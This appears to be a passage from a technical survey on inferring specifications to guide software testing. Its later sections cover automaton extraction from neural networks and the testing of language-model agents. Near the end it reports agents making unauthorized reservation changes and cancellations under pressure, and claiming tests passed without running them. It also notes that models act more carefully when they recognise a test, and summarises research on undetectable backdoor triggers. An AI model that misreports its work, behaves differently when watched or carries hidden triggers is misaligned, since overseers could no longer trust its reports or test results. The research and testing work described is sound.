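A person can recognize a shared fault because people have expectations that don't come from the program. The two programmers who modified `replace` found a fault when Daikon's output contradicted what they believed about a loop. Similarly, a learned model of TinyDTLS showed it reporting decryption errors in response to unencrypted messages. This was harmless in itself, but it led Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues to discover that a connection could break if the last two handshake messages arrived in the wrong order.

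Investigating unexpected behavior can also uncover faults that the model doesn't show. While looking into a PionDTLS handshake that finished without the change-cipher message, the researchers found a more serious fault. The server also accepted unencrypted application data after any completed handshake, so an attacker could insert data into a supposedly secure connection.

A model can expose a fault by surprising its reader only if the reader knows the subject and the model is small enough to read. Experts overlooked the seven faults even though they were examining the models specifically for faults. In the later study, the models of OpenSSL's DTLS client had 387 states, far too many to check by eye. An undocumented business application may have a small model, but if the people who knew the rules have left, no one who reads it will recognize a late fee as wrong.

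## Can an inferred specification choose the next test?

Someone who doesn't know the right late fee won't spot a wrong one in an inferred specification, but could still use the specification to decide what to test next. Nimmer and Ernst objected in 2002 that the specification may add little as a template for new tests, because it already reflects the tests that produced it.

The same paper also shows a more productive use of the rules. Nimmer and Ernst had written tests that covered the code of Java's Vector class, a list that grows as needed. Daikon reported that no element was ever null when the program converted a list to text, which led them to discover that the conversion fails if an element is null. A later release of Java corrected this fault. Other rules revealed that some tests never used a full or an empty stack, or never added enough items to make a queue wrap around to the start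 of its array. In each case, the rule reflected a gap in the tests, and the useful next test was one that broke the rule.

### An 11th job in the queue

Suppose a tester has the log of an undocumented print queue. The longest queue in the log had 10 jobs. Daikon reports that the queue length is at most 10 and that adding a job raises the length by one. The log can't show whether 10 is a built-in limit or just the most jobs queued so far. The first rule therefore suggests a new test, filling the queue with 10 jobs and adding an 11th.

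The two rules contradict each other for this input, because the first allows at most 10 jobs after the addition and the second requires 11. Whatever the queue does, at least one of them will fail:

| Result of adding the 11th job | Rule that fails | What the tester still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The queue grows to 11 | The length is at most 10 | Whether the queue should have a limit |
| The queue refuses the job | Adding a job raises the length by one | Whether 10 is the right limit |
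| The queue accepts the job and drops the oldest one | Adding a job raises the length by one | Whether losing a job is acceptable |

The rules gave the tester a reason to try a new input, a queue longer than 10. But the tester can't tell from the rules which of the three results is right. That requires an outside reference, such as a "queue full" message somewhere in the software or a person who has run the print room.

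The rule also leads only to tests just beyond the values in the log. If the real limit is 100, testing 11 shows that 10 is not the limit, and the revised rule of "at most 11" makes 12 the next test. A sensible tester would skip ahead, but an automatic tool may keep increasing the value by one.

### Keeping only the tests that change the rules

Harder and colleagues used changes in Daikon's output to decide which tests to keep. Their method selects tests but doesn't create them, so it needs a supply of candidates from a person, a random generator or recorded use:

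1. Start with no tests and no rules.
2. Add a candidate test and infer the rules again.
3. Keep the test if the rules changed, and discard it if they didn't.
4. Stop after a chosen number of candidates in a row have changed nothing.

In the absolute-value example, this procedure keeps five of ten candidates. It would also keep the 11th print job, because the queue's response would change the inferred rules whether it accepted or refused the job.

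The researchers tried the method on eight C programs with 163 known faults, stopping after 50 rejections in a row. They compared it with branch coverage, a standard method that adds tests until the tests have taken every branch in the code. Larger sets of tests usually find more faults, so the researchers also compared the methods at equal sizes, using a score on which random selection gets 1.

| Method of choosing tests | Faults found | Average number of tests | Score at equal sizes |
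|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the inferred rules | 50.2% | 19.3 | 1.64 |
| Branch coverage | 48.6% | 28.9 | 1.66 |

When the test sets are the same size, as in the last column, the two methods are practically tied and both clearly beat random selection. The inferred rules appear to do better in the first two columns, where they reveal slightly more faults with a third fewer tests, but that advantage comes from comparing sets of different sizes.

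The methods also tend to find different faults. Of the 134 faults that changed a calculated value but not the program's branching structure, the rule-based method was significantly better at finding 56, and branch coverage was significantly better at finding 24. Of the other 29 faults, each method was better at finding nine. Starting with full branch coverage and then adding tests that changed the rules gave a score of 2.16, compared with 1.70 for branch coverage alone in the same experiment.

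This is good evidence against a broad reading of the objection. Rules inferred from a set of tests can identify which further tests would add something, even when the existing tests cover every branch. The pool of candidate tests may even have given branch coverage an advantage, because earlier researchers had added tests until at least 30 exercised each branch. However, seven of the eight programs had fewer than 1,000 lines.

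Two features of the experiment matter for undocumented systems. First, Daikon recorded values inside the programs, at the start and end of each procedure. Rules based only on a system's external inputs and outputs might distinguish fewer tests. Second, the researchers had a correct version of every program, and counted a fault as found if the faulty version's output differed from the correct version's. The method chose inputs that reached faults, but the researchers needed the correct version to tell that the results were wrong.

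### Looking for inputs that break the rules

A tool can also search for rule-breaking inputs directly. Pacheco (2005), in *Eclat*, describes a tool that does this for Java classes:

1. Daikon infers rules from runs that the tester assumes are correct.
2. Eclat builds new inputs by combining method calls, using the results of earlier calls as material for later ones.
3. It runs each input and records which rules fail at the start and at the end of the call under test.
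4. It sorts the inputs according to the table below.
5. If several suspicious inputs break the same rules, it reports only one of them.

| Rule fails at the start of the call | Rule fails at the end | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal |
| No | Yes | Likely fault |
| Yes | No | New but normal |
| Yes | Yes | Invalid input |

A failure at the start suggests that the caller misused the program, while a failure only at the end suggests that the program itself went wrong. In one experiment, Eclat received a small stack class and eight passing tests. It generated 806 inputs and reported three. One showed that removing an item from an empty stack reduces the item count to −1. Another showed that comparing a stack with "null" causes an error, which all previous studies of this class had missed. The third was a false alarm that revealed only a gap in the original tests.

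In the print queue example, one extra rule can change how Eclat sorts a test. With the two rules about length, Eclat would classify the 11th job as a likely fault whether the queue accepted or refused it. But in the log, the queue also held at most nine jobs before each addition. If Daikon reports that as a third rule, the 11th job also breaks a rule at the start of the call, and Eclat discards it as invalid. *Eclat*, an earlier report on the tool by Pacheco and Ernst, describes a version that reduces this problem by giving less weight to rules about the range of a method's inputs.

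Pacheco ran nine experiments on six sets of programs and judged the inputs against formal specifications. On average, 2.3% of the generated inputs revealed a fault, compared with 30% of those that Eclat reported and 0.92% for JCrasher, a tool that looks only for unexpected errors. Two experiments on the small stack class raised the Eclat average, because three of the four inputs it reported across both revealed faults. Without those two experiments, the average is about 15%, still roughly six times the rate among all generated inputs.

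Shortening the list can discard inputs that reveal faults. In the earlier report, the classifier recognized only 36% of them. Of the inputs it labeled as likely faults, 9% revealed one, and removing near-duplicates raised this to 22%. Pacheco and Ernst also found that inputs with new but apparently normal behavior were no more likely to reveal a fault than inputs with familiar behavior. Inputs with new behavior may still fill gaps in the tests.

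The method does not need a large log. When the researchers kept only the first 10% of each recording, the share of reported inputs that revealed a fault fell from about one in seven to one in ten.

Eclat generates inputs partly at random and then checks whether they break a rule. A tool with access to the source code can instead calculate an input that breaks one. *Feedback-Driven Dynamic Invariant Discovery* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presents iDiscovery, which inserts each of Daikon's rules into the program as a check. It then uses symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a particular branch, including the branch where a check fails. Daikon infers the rules again with the new inputs, and the cycle repeats until the rules stop changing.

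One example is a program that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. The first tests used pedal positions from 0 to 5, and Daikon inferred that the position is never negative and always below 100. The solver then generated the inputs −1000 and 100, which broke these rules. Daikon dropped the first rule and changed the second to "at most 100", so the solver tried 101. The code sets the pedal command to 0 for any position other than 1, 2, 3 or 4. Whether that is safe for a reading of −1000 depends on the sensor and the aircraft's requirements, which none of the rules describe.

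On one version of an aircraft collision-avoidance program, iDiscovery disproved 148 of the 207 rules that Daikon had inferred. The initial tests had also come from symbolic execution, so many false rules were consistent even with systematic tests of the program's paths. Inferred rules can therefore lead to informative new inputs. However, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many faults the new inputs revealed.

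Automatically removing disproved rules can also hide a fault. For the bank's withdrawal function, iDiscovery would find an overdraft and delete the rule that a balance never falls below zero. A tester should therefore read the disproved rules and the inputs that disproved them, as well as the remaining rules.

### Filling gaps in a state machine

A state machine mined from recorded runs doesn't show why a call is missing from a state. The program may forbid the call there, or the tests may never have tried it. The tool Tautoko tries such calls. It starts with models of how Java objects behave, which another tool, ADABU, mines from runs of a test suite (Dallmeier, 2010). Tautoko then changes the existing tests to make a missing call in the relevant state, runs them, and adds the results to the model.

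Saarland University's *Tautoko* project page gives the example of a class that represents a network connection. Connecting twice in a row causes an error. Tests that connect only once can't reveal this restriction, but adding a second "connect" call to a test can.

In *Automatically Generating Test Cases for Specification Mining*, Dallmeier, Knopp and colleagues (2012) evaluated the enriched models with 800 artificial defects in six Java programs. They gave the models to a checker that looks for calls made in the wrong state. The checker would report significantly more real defects and significantly fewer false alarms with the enriched models than with the original ones.

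This result answers a slightly different question from the earlier experiments. The new tests improved a model of how to use a class, and that model then exposed defects in code that used the class. The class was the reference for correct use, since its error messages showed which calls it rejects. If the connection class wrongly allowed users to send data before authenticating, Tautoko would therefore record that sequence as permitted.

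Another way to find gaps is to infer several models from the same runs and look for inputs on which they disagree, as Walkinshaw and Fraser proposed in 2017. In the file example, the two k-tails models agree on all three recordings but disagree about a third read, so the next test should try a third read. In the cash machine example, it should try a third wrong PIN. The models still can't show how many attempts the bank meant to allow.

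### Checking each model while learning

The methods so far start from existing runs. Active automata learning creates its own, and every intermediate model makes predictions about input sequences that nobody has run. Black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced in 1999, uses these predictions to look for faults before the model is complete:

1. The learner builds a model from its queries.
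2. A model checker, a program that searches a state machine for rule violations, compares the model with a list of required properties.
3. If the model predicts a violation, the tool runs that sequence on the system. If the system really does violate the property, the tool has found a fault. If not, the model was wrong, and the learner uses the sequence to correct it.
4. If the model predicts no violation, the tool uses conformance testing to look for a counterexample. If it finds one, the cycle starts again.

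This approach helps most when a model combines behavior the learner has observed separately. For example, the model may predict that a handshake can finish without a certificate, although the learner has never run that whole sequence. It helps less with the file server, because the first, two-state model satisfies the policy that reading requires a login and so predicts no violation. The tool would still need a conformance test to discover the successful read after two logouts.

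Most published applications check the properties only once, on the final model. Pellen and colleagues measured how many queries this wastes, using 77 simulated systems based on models of real protocol software and industrial controllers. Checking earlier models as well cut the total to 3.4% of the queries needed when only the final model was checked. Most of the saving came from conformance testing, which needed only 1.9% as many queries, while learning needed 27.2% as many. In an earlier study of an elevator system, Meinke and Sindhu found that discovering a fault took between 0.003% and 7% of the time needed for complete learning.

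An intermediate model can lead to the right tests even when it is far from complete. One controller had 3,966 states, but models averaging 29 states were enough to reveal all five of the properties it violated. Models averaging 17 states revealed all nine violations in OpenSSL's DTLS client, which has 387 states.

Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with a method that generates tests from the required properties alone, without learning a model. This comparison comes closest to isolating what the inferred model adds, because both methods had the same standard for judging outputs. They repeated each search 50 times for 27 known violations:

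| | Black-box checking | Tests from the properties alone |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found at least once | 27 | 19 |
| Violations found in all 50 runs | 27 | 7 |
| Average number of queries or tests to find a violation | 260 | 1,498 |

The method without a model did worse even though the researchers allowed it ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed. This is strong evidence that a learned model can guide a search toward faults hidden behind long input sequences. But the comparison covers only some of the simpler systems, and these were simulated, so they responded instantly and consistently. Researchers had also already learned models of these systems, so they may be easier cases than an average undocumented application.

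Black-box checking belongs to a family of methods called learning-based testing, in which each test improves a model and the model helps choose further tests. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, reviewed 52 papers on the subject, beginning with theoretical work from the early 1980s. Most of the methods they cover use active automata learning. They cite a study by Meinke and Niu in which learning-based testing found errors faster than random testing because it ran fewer redundant tests. They still describe the field as at an early stage and its potential as underused.

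The general algorithm in the review takes a specification as an input. The inferred model helps select tests, for example where it is uncertain or its prediction conflicts with the specification. A separate step then uses the specification to determine the expected output. For an undocumented system, someone has to supply that specification, even if it contains only a few safety properties. A tester could use rules mined from old logs instead, but each reported violation would then be an open question, like the 11th print job.

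### How far the objection holds

The objection still applies to generators that treat inferred rules as limits. Xie and Notkin encountered this problem with Jov, a forerunner of Eclat that gave Daikon's rules to a commercial test generator. According to Pacheco and Ernst, the inferred rules about valid inputs were often so narrow that the generator produced nothing. Xie and Notkin then removed those rules, but most of the errors Jov found came from invalid inputs. A useful generator has to try inputs beyond those observed while keeping some restrictions on them.

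The objection also partly holds for tools that try to break the rules, because they can test only what their rules express. A rule about queue length leads such a tool to try longer queues, but never to have two people add a job at the same moment or someone unplug the printer. Harder and colleagues' method can identify such a test as new if the test changes the rules, but another source must supply it first.

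The experiments that counted faults all relied on an outside reference, whether a correct version of the program, a formal specification or a list of safety properties. A team with an undocumented application may have only a few people who can judge whether a result looks right, and their time is limited, so choosing tests well matters even more. Eclat generated an average of 1,338 inputs per run and reported five. A former print-room manager could probably say what should happen in five unusual cases, but nobody is likely to do that for all 1,338.

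## What can be recovered from the behavior of neural networks and AI agents?

The print queue had no documentation, but its code still contains a programmer's decision about how many jobs it could hold. A neural network has no such line of code, because training produces its behavior by adjusting many numerical weights until it gives good answers on examples. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so even its developers have to infer them.

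Two further difficulties arise with language models and with AI agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a booking database. Their inputs are open-ended text, so a tester must first group messages under labels to create an input alphabet. Their outputs also vary between runs. An agent may ask for confirmation before canceling a booking in one conversation and cancel immediately in the next. If it skips the question in 5% of conversations, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

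### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) avoided both difficulties in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* by studying small recurrent networks that accept or reject strings of characters. Such a network reads one character at a time and updates an internal list of numbers after each. The researchers ran L* on these networks, using each network's outputs to answer the output queries.

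To answer equivalence queries, the method divided the network's possible internal states into regions, starting with a single region, and treated each region as one state of a second, rough machine. When this machine and the L* hypothesis disagreed on an input, the method ran the network on that input to see which was wrong. If the hypothesis was wrong, L* received the input as a counterexample. If the rough machine was wrong, the method split a region in two. Agreement between the two machines did not prove that either matched the network.

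The method worked well on networks that had learned a simple rule. For 36 of 54 networks trained on small, randomly generated languages, it recovered the training language exactly.

The method was also useful for networks that only appeared to have learned the rule. One network learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It found seven counterexamples in total, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. The network had misclassified three of the seven, and in the other four only the method's hypothesis about the network was wrong.

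The ordinary test had missed these errors partly because its strings came from the same generator as the training strings, and that generator made invalid addresses by altering valid ones. The extraction itself failed, since after three minutes L* had produced a 134-state hypothesis that classified the training strings hardly better than chance. The search for counterexamples was therefore more useful than the resulting model. But Weiss and colleagues could count "25.net" as an error only because they had defined a valid address in advance.

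### Small transformers

Today's language models are transformers, which use all the earlier symbols at each step instead of updating one running state. Two papers from 2026 adapt automaton learning to transformers, but so far only for very restricted cases.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, use automata whose transitions carry numbers. Multiplying the numbers along each path and adding up the paths gives a value for every string, such as the probability that a model will produce it. The conversion has two steps:

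1. They rewrite the transformer's attention step, a weighted average over earlier symbols, as running totals that a recurrent network could keep.
2. They fill in a table with a row for each possible beginning of a string, a column for each possible ending, and the network's output for each combination. If every row is a mixture of the same few rows, an automaton with equally few states can reproduce the table. Otherwise, they approximate it.

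They also propose an identity test, which uses samples from a language model to check whether its outputs follow nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. If the model passes, a tester could analyze the automaton instead. But the match is only approximate, so with a tolerance of 1%, the automaton could omit a harmful answer that the model gives once in a thousand times.

The conversion covers a one-layer transformer and strings of limited length, whereas large language models have dozens of layers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, even beginnings of at most two fragments would require 2.5 billion rows. The running totals also depend on the last symbol of the string, which is unavailable to a network reading from left to right until it reaches the end.

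da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, need only yes-or-no answers, so their method works on any network that accepts or rejects strings. They study languages with nested brackets. An ordinary finite state machine can't match brackets nested to any depth, so they convert each string into a tree and learn an automaton that reads trees. To check a hypothesis, they compare it with the network on random trees, which gives the same kind of statistical guarantee as Angluin's random tests.

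An earlier method queried the network only about strings with balanced brackets and assumed it rejected all others, so it would have missed a network that wrongly accepted "(()". da Silva and Yovine query the unbalanced strings too. If the network accepts even one, no grammar of the assumed kind describes it. Finding no accepted string proves much less, because the learner doesn't choose these strings as a representative sample.

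For a transformer trained to recognize balanced brackets of one type, the earlier method produced an automaton with two states. An automaton that also covered unbalanced strings needed up to 53 states. The grammars derived from the two automata agreed on every balanced string in a random sample, so the extra states described the network's behavior on unbalanced strings, which the earlier method had assumed away rather than tested.

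### State machines from agent traces

An agent's actions may be easier to summarize than the network that chooses them, because the agent has a limited set of tools. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build state machines from recorded runs as follows:

1. Replace each message with a label, such as the name of the tool it calls.
2. Combine the labeled runs into a prefix tree.
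3. Merge all states that the agent reached by the same last action.
4. Remove any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

While k-tails merges states with similar futures, this method uses only the most recent step. Given enough recordings of the cash machine, it would produce a start state and one state each for inserting the card, entering a wrong PIN and getting the card back. If one wrong PIN can follow another, the resulting state machine allows any number of them. The method recovers which actions directly follow which, but Cho and colleagues acknowledge that, because of Gold's theorem, they can't recover the process that generated the runs.

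They applied the method to 12 public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers or serve customers. The machines had 7 to 43 states. The number of states is always the number of labels plus one, and the researchers chose how to assign the labels, so the small numbers are not evidence that agents behave simply. For one coding agent, they grouped 175 different commands into seven categories.

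The machines capture some of the order of steps. On average they could follow at least 99.7% of each new run, and they rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled. They were worse at detecting a missing step. When the researchers deleted one step from runs of a telecom customer-service agent, the machine still accepted 39% of the shortened runs. An agent that skips a required check could produce such a run.

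A run's fit to the machine also does not indicate whether the agent succeeded. Cho and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Fit alone scored about 0.5, which is chance. They therefore trained a classifier on runs labeled as successes or failures, using features such as how often a run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how unusual the transitions were. On new runs, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across nine datasets.

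These predictions are useful, but they rely on labels to define success, and the state machine may add little to them. On the SWE-agent coding dataset, per-state features scored 0.813 in one comparison, while features of the action sequence without the states scored 0.793. A simple monitor for the same agent flagged failing runs after about a third of their steps, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.904. But 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

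### One machine for four language models

Three of the datasets come from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In each, four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic performed the same tasks. A single machine built from all their runs fitted every model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the software around a model shapes the structure of its behavior more than the model does.

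The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the machine already included almost every pair of consecutive actions from all four models. A fairer test is to build a machine from one model's runs and try it on another's. The average fit on this test was 0.96 for the airline, 0.97 for the shop and 0.99 for the phone company, so the models do share much of their structure. This is unsurprising, since they had the same tools and had to wait for a tool's result or a customer's reply before continuing.

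The description is also too coarse to show some important differences. On these datasets, successful and failed runs produced machines with the same structure, so fitting the same machine to two models doesn't show that they behave alike. The models do seem to differ in how often they take each transition. Failure predictors had an average AUROC of 0.88 on the model that supplied their training runs, but 0.79 on the others. The structure was more informative for SWE-agent, where successful runs used only 9 of the 25 states and failed runs used all of them.

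Labels of success and failure can also guide the mining itself, but a few labeled runs can still produce a false rule. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) describes an agent that must cross a grid without falling into a hole. From two successful runs and two falls, the miner inferred that the agent may not move upwards. This rule separated the four runs correctly but had nothing to do with the game. More data corrected it, but an agent that followed the new rules fell into a hole that no run had visited.

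### Rules from an agent's documents

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes rules from documents instead of runs. The network has no written specification, but an agent's developers write tool definitions and a system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. AgenTest extracts rules from both. It also has a language model propose rules from general knowledge of the business, then discards those that refer to things absent from the agent's environment.

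In one example, Alice asks an airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. The prompt tells the agent to identify the user, but neither the prompt nor the tool definitions state that the user must own the reservation. AgenTest writes each rule as a condition, a request and a required behavior, such as "Given that a reservation belongs to someone else, when a customer asks to change it, then the agent must not change it." To test the rule, AgenTest sets up a database that meets the condition, has a simulated customer make the request, and checks the agent's messages, tool calls and changes to the data.

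Applied to the three τ²-bench agents, the method produced 551 rules, which the researchers checked by hand:

| Source of the rules | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 261 | 91.2% |
| Tool definitions | 68 | 100% |
| Domain knowledge | 222 | 80.6% |

The agents violated 89 rules when running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 on Qwen-3.8-Flash. The researchers reviewed every run, so these figures don't depend on an automatic judge. Only 6 of the 89 DeepSeek violations appeared with a cooperative customer. The rest appeared when the customer used tactics such as agreeing to a change before the agent had listed its details. About 60% of the faulty runs left no sign of the fault in the final state of the database.

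The two models also differed in how they broke the rules, even though they had the same instructions and tools. One rule forbids sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. In tests with the cooperative customer, DeepSeek broke it 69% of the time and Qwen 32%. The researchers left this rule out of the totals because it would have added the same violation to every method they compared.

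No document stated the rules broken in 45 of the 89 violations for DeepSeek and 44 of the 121 for Qwen. Domain knowledge was therefore valuable, although it also produced about two-thirds of the incorrect rules. AgentPex, the tool presented in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), extracts only rules that the instructions state explicitly. In an airline conversation that τ²-bench had scored as perfect, AgentPex found four messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call. Explicit rules are safer to enforce, but checking them can't reveal the unauthorized change to Bob's reservation.

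### Testing an agent through its chat window

Without documents, Quan and colleagues would lose the 329 rules they took from prompts and tool definitions. The other 222 would also be at risk, because the language model used the list of tools to propose them and the filter relied on the prompt and the database structure. A tester with only a chat window couldn't create a reservation for Bob or see which tools the agent called. In the tests with a cooperative customer, 85% of AgenTest's checks were code that examined tool calls and stored data. The tester would be left with a language model's general idea of how an airline should treat its customers.

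Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, show how far a tester can get with so little. Their tool AgentEval works in four steps:

1. A language model holds 12 to 16 conversations with the agent.
2. It labels each of the agent's replies and links the labels that follow one another, which gives a graph much like Cho and colleagues' state machines.
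3. For each point in the graph, it writes tests that disturb the conversation there, for example by saying "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation.
4. It runs the tests, and a separate judge decides from the conversation alone whether the agent passed.

The graph shows where the agent asked for confirmation, but not that it must always do so. The language model adds that expectation when it writes the test. These tests found serious faults. An airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message. A banking agent read out a customer's stored card details after the customer had given the wrong ones.

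The graph also helped choose the tests. With at most 50 tests per agent, AgentEval covered an average of 39 to 46 different checks that an agent should enforce. When the language model received only a summary of the graph and did not have to write tests for each point, it covered two to seven fewer checks.

Judging the results was harder. A second language model, which could see the agents' code and policies, judged the runs of these tests. Over five repetitions on four agents, it attributed 81 failed runs to real faults, but people who compared the runs with the policies confirmed only 43. The judge also marked as failures 3% to 7% of the runs in which the agent had behaved correctly, which probably adds several dozen false alarms. A tester without the policies would have had to separate the real faults from the false alarms in all these reports by judgment alone.

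Some of AgentEval's other tests replay a successful conversation and treat the prices in it as correct, so they miss a wrong baggage fee that the agent has always quoted. AgentEval also can't detect an error that never appears in the agent's replies, such as a wrong entry in the database.

Records of real use can provide realistic test situations if a person defines the standard for judging behavior. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a developer to describe an unwanted behavior, such as claiming that tests passed without running them. Their system searches real sessions for examples and gives another model the conversation up to just before each bad decision. Language models then grade that model's next turn against criteria based on the description.

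The system built 4,125 such tests from about 250,000 sessions, and nine leading models passed 26.7% of them on average. Every test starts from a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. The method also requires someone to think of the behavior and describe it.

### Test awareness and planted triggers

Rules inferred from tests describe an agent's normal behavior only if the agent acts the same way outside those tests. Models sometimes recognize signs of a test, and if they then act more carefully, the inferred rules will make them look safer than they are.

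Someone may have trained a network to misbehave only when an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to build such a trigger from a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key can't feasibly find the trigger by querying the network.
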